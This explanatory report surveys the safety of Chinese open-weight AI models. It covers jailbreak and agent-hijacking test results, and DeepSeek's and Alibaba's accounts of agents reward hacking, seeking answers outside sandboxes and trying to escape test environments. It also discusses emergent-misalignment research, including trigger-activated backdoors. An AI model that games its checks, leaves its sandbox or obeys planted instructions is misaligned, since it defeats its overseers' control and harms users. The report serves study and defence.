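Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a jailbreak gets harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests from R1 alone and to 20 from a competitor's model alone. If DeepSeek's outside system catches 90 per cent of the harmful exchanges, only six get through, and DeepSeek's service is safer than the competitor's bare model. But the system doesn't come with the download, so an American who runs R1 on her own computers gives her users a model that answers all 60. The same difference applies to any open-weight model whose developer relies on an outside filter.

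The result with the filter applies to people who use DeepSeek's website, but anyone building on the weights needs the result without it. A company that publishes only the result with the filter leads those builders to think the model is safer than it is. By publishing the comparison for the model without the filter, DeepSeek told American developers that they would need a filter of their own.

The figure with the filter deserves more caution. Staff at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably running, and called the results "hardly encouraging".

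DeepSeek has not been equally open about every later model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticises the company for releasing V3.2 without making clear whether it had tested the model for safety, although the article considers V3.2 unlikely to be dangerous. The omission would matter more for a stronger model because DeepSeek cannot withdraw the weights once it has published them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that outside testers got past V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in May 2026.

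### Alibaba's filter

Americans who need a filter can use one from another Chinese company, Alibaba, which released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. Qwen3Guard is a set of small open-weight models that classify text rather than chat. One version checks a whole prompt or answer. The other checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so an operator can stop a harmful reply partway through.

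Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial. The controversial label is for material whose harm depends on the setting. A children's homework service would block both unsafe and controversial answers, while a service for adult novelists might block only the unsafe ones. Alibaba's team trained the filter on more than a million labelled prompts and answers.

Qwen3Guard did better than earlier filters in Alibaba's own tests, but those scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in a use Alibaba did not have in mind, such as a military assistant. A question about how much explosive will breach a steel door is routine for a combat engineer, but a civilian filter will probably flag it. An American contractor would have to measure how often Qwen3Guard blocks such legitimate questions, and perhaps retrain the filter on the contractor's own examples.

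She should also look at its category for politically sensitive topics. If a filter reports the category along with the verdict, the operator can ignore one category and keep the others, which isn't possible with a single combined score.

### Why agents cheat in training

Companies train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even if it is reward hacking. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and scored it by points. The agent found that it could circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and beat human players' scores without finishing the race.

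A simplified calculation shows how fast cheating can spread. Suppose an agent does a task honestly in 99 attempts out of 100 and succeeds in 30 per cent of those. In the other attempt it uses a cheat that the checker always accepts. If each round of training produces behaviour in proportion to what scored in the previous round, then

new odds of cheating = old odds × (cheat's success rate ÷ honest success rate)

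The odds of cheating rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, in every round, so cheating grows from 1 per cent of attempts to about 3, 10, 27 and then 55 per cent.

A better checker slows the growth of cheating. If it catches half the cheats, the odds of cheating still grow by two-thirds each round. Cheating becomes rarer only when the checker catches more than 70 per cent of cheats, because cheating then earns less reward on average than honest work. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time, the checker has to catch more than 90 per cent. Real training is more complicated, but this is why companies that give their agents harder tasks also need better checkers.

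### DeepSeek's account of misbehaving agents

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released with the model in September 2026, has one of the most detailed Chinese accounts of this problem. DeepSeek writes that its agents frequently tried to cheat during training or crashed the environment by accident. Some looked for answers outside their assigned environment.

The report includes several countermeasures that another developer could copy. The first is in the design of the training tasks, which DeepSeek uses agents to write from real software projects. One agent chooses a starting point and writes the checks that a solution must pass, and another builds an isolated workspace and removes anything that might give the solution away. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspector agent reads their attempts, looking for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent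 fixes the task and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek also reviews a task whenever it returns in a later training run, since a stronger agent may find a cheat that earlier ones missed.

DeepSeek sets separate file and network restrictions for each agent. If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as a failure, and the training system receives what DeepSeek calls a "repercussion" signal. In the calculation above, such a signal would lower the benefit of reckless behaviour. DeepSeek does not report how much cheating each measure prevented, so an American developer would have to test the measures to find out.

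When DeepSeek tested the finished model on coding tasks, it also restricted internet access, deleted the projects' edit histories, and removed leftover files that might have contained answers. It still saw agents looking for exploits during tests, and it asked other researchers to design future benchmarks with this in mind.

The admission affects how readers should interpret the model's scores. On CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 per cent, ahead of 84.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek gives CyberGym as its example of exploit-seeking, so some of V4.1-Flash's score may come from solutions that the benchmark's makers did not intend. Competitors' scores may have the same flaw, and DeepSeek helpfully tells readers to check.

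The cyber results are also the closest thing in the report's evaluation section to a test of dangerous capabilities. On ExploitGym the model scored 15.3 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for its predecessor, V4-Flash, and 33.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek presents its cyber scores as the best of any open-source model and asks people to use the skills for defence. The section also tests reasoning, coding, office work and image analysis, but it doesn't test for harmful answers or jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse to help a hacker.

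DeepSeek published a separate paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), on the platform that runs its agents. A developer who asks for a workspace sets its memory, lifetime and network rules, and chooses among four kinds of isolation, from a single function call to a complete virtual machine. The developer is responsible for choosing isolation strong enough for the task. During V4.1's training, the platform had to run millions of workspaces at once. DeepSeek divides its machines into separate groups to keep a failure in one experiment from spreading to others.

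The platform paper and the V4.1-Flash report are probably more useful to an American laboratory than another jailbreak score, because they describe working methods for containing agents during training at a scale few universities can reach. These methods also help train stronger agents, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them even if they care little about safety.

### The other companies' reports

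Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared the 2026 technical papers of Chinese developers in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. The table lists what each company reported about its own models.

| Company | Behaviour it reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents looked for answers outside the test environment despite restrictions, and brought down internal systems |
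| Z.AI | Agents looked for answers outside the test environment |
| Xiaomi | Agents looked for answers outside the test environment |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing |
| MiniMax | Models cheated when writing mathematical proofs and when trained as realistic chatbots |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its test environment |

American developers can learn from these reports that reward hacking is unlikely to be one laboratory's mistake. Competing companies, working separately, ran into the same problem that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. But the companies share much of their training method, so the shared problem may come from that method and might disappear under a different one.

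The gaps in what the companies publish are harder to interpret. MiniMax wrote frankly about cheating in two areas but did not say whether its agents tried to leave their environment. Moonshot also did not say, and it blamed the crashes on capable agents that "explore more aggressively". Its silence was not evidence that its agents behaved better than the others, since an American start-up, Frontier Security, saw Kimi K3 go online in August in a misconfigured test environment.

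None of the companies has reported an agent that broke through a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation's systems. Colville knew of no outside evaluator with evidence of such a case, though the Indian newspaper The Tribune had reported in September that Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies decide what goes into their technical papers and may leave such an event out.

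### Alibaba on checking an agent's work

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team offers a more general account of why cheating persists. It argues that coding agents now produce complicated solutions easily, and that checking those solutions reliably has become harder than producing them, which reverses the old assumption that checking is easier.

The team judges a checker by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Roughly, it has to be practical to run on a vast number of attempts, measure what the developer wants, and withstand an agent that tries to fool it. It is difficult to build a checker that meets all three criteria. A human expert may judge a program faithfully but cannot read a million of them. An automatic test can handle that many, but an agent may learn to pass it with a program that does nothing useful.

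The Qwen team tried four kinds of checker, each on a different kind of work. It used automatic tests for general coding, a written list of criteria for the visible parts of websites, the user's judgment for real-world agent tasks, and another agent for long projects. The team reports that checkers designed for a particular task reduced reward hacking and improved the quality of the work, both on public benchmarks and on Alibaba's internal ones, which outsiders cannot run.

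Its main conclusion is that no fixed scoring rule will keep working as the agent improves, so developers must improve the checker along with it. This goes slightly beyond what the experiments show, since the failure of a few fixed rules doesn't prove that all of them must fail, but the advice is sensible. An American company that uses old tests on a newer agent should assume the agent can cheat on some of them.

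In late September another Alibaba paper compared how often models try to leave a test environment to get answers. Alibaba Token Hub, the group that includes the Qwen team, tested Qwen3.8 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 tried most often, according to Colville, and Qwen3.8 also made attempts.

Alibaba competes with Z.AI, so the ranking is somewhat suspect until someone else repeats the test. The finding about Qwen3.8 is easier to believe, because Alibaba had no reason to invent it. The comparison is evidence of what the models tend to try, but the researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. A company choosing an agent would still need to know how well its own environment would withstand such attempts. Still, it is unusual for a Chinese developer to compare American and Chinese models directly, and the comparison gives American companies an outside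 measurement of their own products.

### Why disclosure is voluntary

Chinese companies can withhold such results because no general rule requires them to publish. On 14 September 2026 the standards committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers many of the behaviours that the companies describe. The risks it lists include models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities, gain access to outside resources without permission, break out of test environments or improve themselves. Under the framework, developers should also check safety during training.

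The framework is guidance, as technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Developers can ignore it without breaking the law, and it gives independent evaluators no legal right to watch a model in training. SemiAnalysis adds that the framework creates no mandatory duties that grow with a model's abilities. A developer that follows the advice will produce the test results that foreign readers want, but does not have to publish them.

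China's binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, so a company that only posts a model's weights for download may have fewer duties. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. The safety information this produces goes to officials.

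Since 2025 Chinese companies have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they have no duty to tell the public. American federal law has no comprehensive public-disclosure requirement either, and the public first heard of the July break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face, before OpenAI published its own account. In October 2026 researchers reported a fleet of agents with links to Tencent that was collecting information from a map app. Tencent's AI division then acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior", said that it came from evaluations of other companies' models, and denied any deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

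Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that DeepSeek was among the seventeen Chinese companies that signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024. The signatories promised to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that most of them have not published any test results.

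Their reasons are partly commercial. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing anything that might damage the reputations they are struggling to build abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference, adds that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Several people Asia Society staff met there also blamed American limits on advanced chips, which leave less computing power for tests. Scarce chips may well explain why a company tests less, but they cannot explain why it would withhold results it already has. Running a set of 21,000 questions such as SALAD-Bench also takes little computing power for a company that runs millions of agents.

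Some companies act on safety without publishing much about it. Headlines in AI Safety in China between September and late October 2026 covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's offensive cyber skills. A company presumably measures a model's hacking skills before limiting them, and American readers would learn more from those measurements than from the decision to limit the model.

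China has started to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. If the standard requires tests but lets companies decide whether to publish the results, Chinese regulators will learn much more about these agents, while American engineers will learn little.

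## Outside tests of Chinese open-weight models, and experiments that use them

An American engineer who downloads a Chinese model can test its safety without waiting for its developer to publish results. She can repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change the model behind an online service without telling anyone. She can also retrain the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes while the model generates an answer.

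*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists this access among the benefits of open weights. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own work on what happens inside models, is impossible without it. In separate guidance, UK AISI names full-access audits, in which the auditor works with the model itself, as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. The other is careful selection of the training data, which only the developer can do.

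### The first tests of DeepSeek

Outsiders tested DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, all of which worked. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a model is weak but not to measure small differences. A model that blocked 6 per cent of such prompts on average would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty.

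The American government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its first results in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

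When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which it defines as planting malicious instructions in data an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

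An engineer can't work out from a ratio of 12 how often her agent would fail, because the ratio could describe a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or one from 5 to 60. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a planted instruction works 5 per cent of the time, someone who sends 20 such emails has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next two reports dealt mostly with the models' capabilities. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. The published summary has no jailbreak or hijacking rates.

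CAISI measures political bias by asking about Chinese history and politics and counting how many Communist Party talking points the answers agree with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American tester who asked only in English would miss most of this bias.

The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is most useful for its method. CAISI (2026) adapts a model from school testing in which each AI system i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that system i solves task j is

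p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts the abilities to a points scale. A lead of 400 points means about ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

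CAISI then estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly matching GPT-5 at its release. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were private, so V4 Pro could not have trained on the answers to those. On PortBench, a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

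### GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI tested safety again, this time on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. The results are more mixed than DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on the model.

For that test, CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The attacker had four possible goals and could hide instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination, the testers tried 31 public attacks on one set of cases, chose the best, and measured its success on a separate set. Using the same cases for both steps would have exaggerated the success of an attack that did well by chance.

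An attacker targeting GLM-5.2 specifically would go beyond public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept refining its attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This harder test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was presented. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) step by step and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

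Z.AI had published no results of its own on cyber skills, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures filled a gap in the company's documentation.

CAISI's report also shows how easily an outside tester can mismeasure a model. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.AI appears to serve that version, and then reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for errors. On mathematics, it had to use a prompt that Z.AI supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

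### The British tests and Kimi K3

UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on the same models. It used 70 short tasks at four levels, from tasks for people with a general technical background to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience, as well as simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On short cyber tasks, the British and American testers both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

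Safeguards hardly hindered the British tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but the testers could continue after a few more attempts. This fits the finding of Struppek and colleagues, who got past its safeguards almost every time.

The tests were also cheap. At advertised prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so a tester could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. UK AISI used other providers for the Chinese models, so its actual costs may have differed.

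*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights. The hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this offensive work.

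K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

| Model | Tester and date | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak; its agents were 12 times more likely to be hijacked |
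| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | No rates in the summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | No rates in the summary |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Similar to an American model 6 months older | No public hijacking attack worked; no refusals in ten exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Well behind the leading models on cyber tasks | Did not stop offensive cyber tasks |

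### A security analyst's reading

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses many of these results to argue that Chinese models are cause for alarm. He says Washington should judge them by what they can do, whether or not American models are better, because a model that can run a cyber attack is dangerous even if it is eight months behind. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and the Energy Department to test the models in secret as well.

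Remler's most useful evidence for testers is that refusals of harmful biology questions fell sharply when some companies moved to reasoning models. Tencent's Hunyuan went from refusing 98 per cent of the questions to 6 per cent, and ByteDance's Doubao from 96 to 7. Refusal rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler concludes that the companies adjust their models to match published scores instead of building safety in. That may be true, but public tests are also meant to help companies find and fix faults. Either way, an engineer cannot assume that a safety result for one version holds for the next.

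Parts of his argument go further than the evidence. He writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risk, although he also reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biology questions. He says Chinese models agree more with the Party in each new generation. DeepSeek's rate of agreement in Chinese rose from 9.3 to 25.7 per cent between R1 and R1-0528, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released later, scored about 14 per cent. CAISI also warns that it enlarged its set of questions between the two reports, so scores from the two reports are not directly comparable.

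Remler disputes the common claim that a Chinese model is harmless if it runs on American computers, because it sends no data to China. He accepts that local hosting removes some risks, but says that the political slant and the weakness to planted instructions come with the weights. He cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that prompts on politically sensitive subjects made R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. Contractors who use a Chinese model to write code can test for this effect themselves.

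He also reports that procurement records show the Chinese military adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. American testers who study the public weights may learn something about systems the United States could one day face, although the Chinese military has probably retrained its copies.

### Bare weights against guarded services

The most common technical objection to these comparisons is that they are uneven. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so DeepSeek's outside filter was absent. A filter would have to catch about 91 per cent of the harmful answers to bring the jailbreak rate down from 94 per cent to the American 8 per cent. DeepSeek's own website may come closer to the American rate than CAISI's figures suggest.

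In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested the American models' safety with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. That comparison suits a contractor choosing between an American service and a downloaded model, but judging which company trained its model more carefully would require comparing the models without filters on either side. The DeepSeek study included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among the American models, but NIST gives only a combined American figure in its summary.

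CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters when it measured ability, because refusals would have hidden what the models can do. The report's ability and safety chapters therefore describe American models in two different states, and combining their results would describe a product that is not for sale.

Because users can also retrain a downloaded model to drop its refusals, CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse.

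### Whether to trust the testers

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objects that it contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. Hartford is right that weakness to jailbreaks is different from a hidden backdoor. But CAISI's main safety claim was about weakness, and an agent that obeys a stranger's email can do a lot of damage without a backdoor.

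The figures are more believable than Lutnick's remarks for three reasons. CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese companies, finding that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2 and that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's own paper in *Nature* also found R1 easier to jailbreak than its competitors. And because the weights are public, sceptics can test the same models on their own questions.

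Outside researchers cannot rerun CAISI's exact tests because the hijacking, cyber and biology sets are private. CAISI has a good reason for this, since companies could train on public questions, but readers have to rely on its honesty for the precise rates. Results can also differ without any bias. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on a public exploit-building benchmark in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the joint report with Britain two weeks later. The difference probably comes from the set-up, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

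Official tests are not guaranteed to continue either. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in CAISI.

These tests also leave out some questions that matter to the armed forces. *Hawkish AI?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, tested DeepSeek on foreign-policy crisis scenarios that CSIS had already used with other language models. It warns that off-the-shelf models, wherever they come from, are inconsistent in a crisis and often favor escalation.

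### A Qwen model that learned more than bad code

Researchers outside China also use Chinese open-weight models to study problems that all language models may share. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took models that already behaved well and retrained them on 6,000 short examples. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples dealt with ethics, politics or people.

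The team then asked the models ordinary open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer on how well it fitted human values and whether it made sense, and the team left out answers that made no sense. After the retraining, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, and some said that AI should enslave humans. Before the retraining, it gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

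GPT-4o's weights are private, and the team could retrain it only through OpenAI's paid service. To test whether the effect was limited to OpenAI's models, they repeated the experiment on open-weight models from Alibaba and Mistral. Of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, showed the strongest effect, giving misaligned answers about 5 per cent of the time.

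Two controls help to explain the result. Models trained on the same amount of secure code stayed well behaved, so retraining alone was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The harm seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that quietly gives users dangerous code is acting badly, and training a model to do this apparently leads to other kinds of bad behaviour.

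In a further experiment, the team added the flawed code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so it would have passed a safety test that didn't include the trigger. This matters to any organisation that buys a model someone else has retrained, whatever country the original came from.

The Qwen result alone would have been weak evidence, because five per cent is low and the retrained coder often gave confused answers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, improved the experiment with new training data, including bad medical advice, and used several sizes of Qwen along with models from Google and Meta. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers made sense, compared with 67 per cent for the earlier set-up. The effect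 also appeared in a model of only half a billion parameters, small enough for a laptop.

### Persona vectors

Showing that a model has gone wrong is easier than finding out what changed inside it, which requires access to its activations. A team in Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers attempted this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper is by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Owain Evans, who led the work on emergent misalignment.

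A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The team worked mainly on evil, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and hallucination. To find the direction for sycophancy, they asked the model the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions to be frank, and recorded the activations during each answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

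v = average activation in sycophantic answers − average activation in frank answers

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for non-sycophantic ones. Then v is (2, 0), so only the first number matters for this trait. A new answer with activations (2.8, 0.4) is almost as far along v as the average sycophantic answer, so a monitor would flag it. A real layer of the Qwen model has 3,584 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

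The team also used the vector to change the model's answers. While the model is writing, they replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where α is a number they choose. A positive α made answers more sycophantic and a negative one made them less so. This is evidence that the direction helps to cause the trait, since adding a direction that was only correlated with the trait would not change it.

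The team then retrained the models on flawed data, including insecure code and wrong medical advice, and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. The distance predicted how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A contractor could make the same measurement on her own retrained model before running any behavioural tests.

She could also use the vector during retraining. The team found that adding the vector to the model's activations during training left it with less of the unwanted trait afterwards. A plausible reason is that training no longer has to shift the model's parameters toward the trait to fit the data. This reduced general ability less than subtracting the vector from a finished model did.

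The method works only for traits that the researchers think of in advance, and the team relied on another language model's scores. Both models tested were small by 2025 standards. Outsiders can now check whether one direction captures a trait as well in a model a hundred times larger, because models of that size have been released with open weights.

### How widely people use Chinese weights

Download counts suggest that many people could do such work. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Demand varies by model, however. CAISI reported that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

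Alibaba's Qwen family has by far the largest total, over 700 million according to CNAS (2026). CNAS also says that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. Retrained versions are another sign of use, since making them takes work. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI's DeepSeek report found that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the main American providers combined.

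Download counts are a weak measure of how much a model is used. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a laboratory may fetch a model once and run a hundred experiments on it. None of these counts distinguishes a safety researcher from a company building a shopping assistant, or an American from anyone else. They do show that Qwen is easy to get and familiar to many engineers, which makes it a natural choice for an experiment that others should be able to repeat.

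### Chinese research or American material

The studies of emergent misalignment and persona vectors used Alibaba's Qwen models, but the questions, methods and analysis came from researchers outside China. A supplier of laboratory mice is not usually credited with the medical findings, and by that reasoning Qwen's weights are material for American and European research.

Alibaba deserves slightly more credit than the comparison suggests, because it released Qwen2.5 in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, which let researchers test whether an effect depends on size without switching to a different family of models. But the company didn't have safety experiments particularly in mind, and researchers could have used other models. Persona vectors also worked on Llama, and emergent misalignment appeared first in GPT-4o. Without Qwen, both findings would probably still exist, with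 somewhat weaker evidence that they hold across models.

That could change if American companies keep their best models closed. GLM-5.2 was probably the best choice available anywhere in June 2026 for someone studying the internals of a model near the frontier.

Some Chinese open-weight models are themselves safety research. Alibaba's filter Qwen3Guard and Shanghai AI Laboratory's monitor AgentDoG are the results of labelling and training meant to catch harmful behaviour. Americans who run either one are using Chinese safety work directly, while those who retrain a Qwen coding model on bad code are using a Chinese product to do their own safety research.

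Chinese developers also learn from outside tests. CAISI's report measured where GLM-5.2's refusals fail, and Z.AI can use those results, free of charge, to fix the failures.

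## Methods and datasets reused in each direction

The use of Chinese models is fairly easy to trace because researchers who run an experiment on a Qwen model name it in their papers. Methods and datasets are harder to trace because people rewrite, combine and rename them. A citation shows only that an author knew of a paper. Working code is stronger evidence, because someone thought the paper worth implementing, and the best evidence is a change in what someone built. The clearest American example of such a change comes from Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

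### Livermore and the Wuhan recipe

In April 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues at Livermore wrote that they "follow the adversarial training approach" of Wang and colleagues, who had published their method from Wuhan University and Singapore's Sea AI Lab in February 2023. Both teams used TRADES, which balances accuracy against stable answers, and gave stability the same weight. They also kept a running average of the model's parameters with the same decay rate and mixed real images with generated ones. The Livermore team cites the 2023 paper at least ten times in its main text, both for the method it copies and for the score it wants to beat.

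Livermore's own contribution was to ask how best to spend a fixed amount of computing power. The team trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. It then fitted the loss L, the measure of error on altered pictures, to a formula:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

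Wang and colleagues found that training on better generated images makes a model more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues built this finding into their formula by making B and E depend on FID, a score for how far generated images differ from real ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

E = E₀ × (1 + FID)^ε

E₀ is the loss that would remain with perfect images, and ε sets how quickly it rises as image quality falls. B follows the same pattern. In the team's fit, E is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images.

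The formula implied that the 2023 team had trained too large a network for its computing budget. Livermore tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters on the same budget. This smaller network reached 71.59 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69 per cent for the 2023 network of 267 million parameters. With a larger budget, Livermore reached 73.71 per cent.

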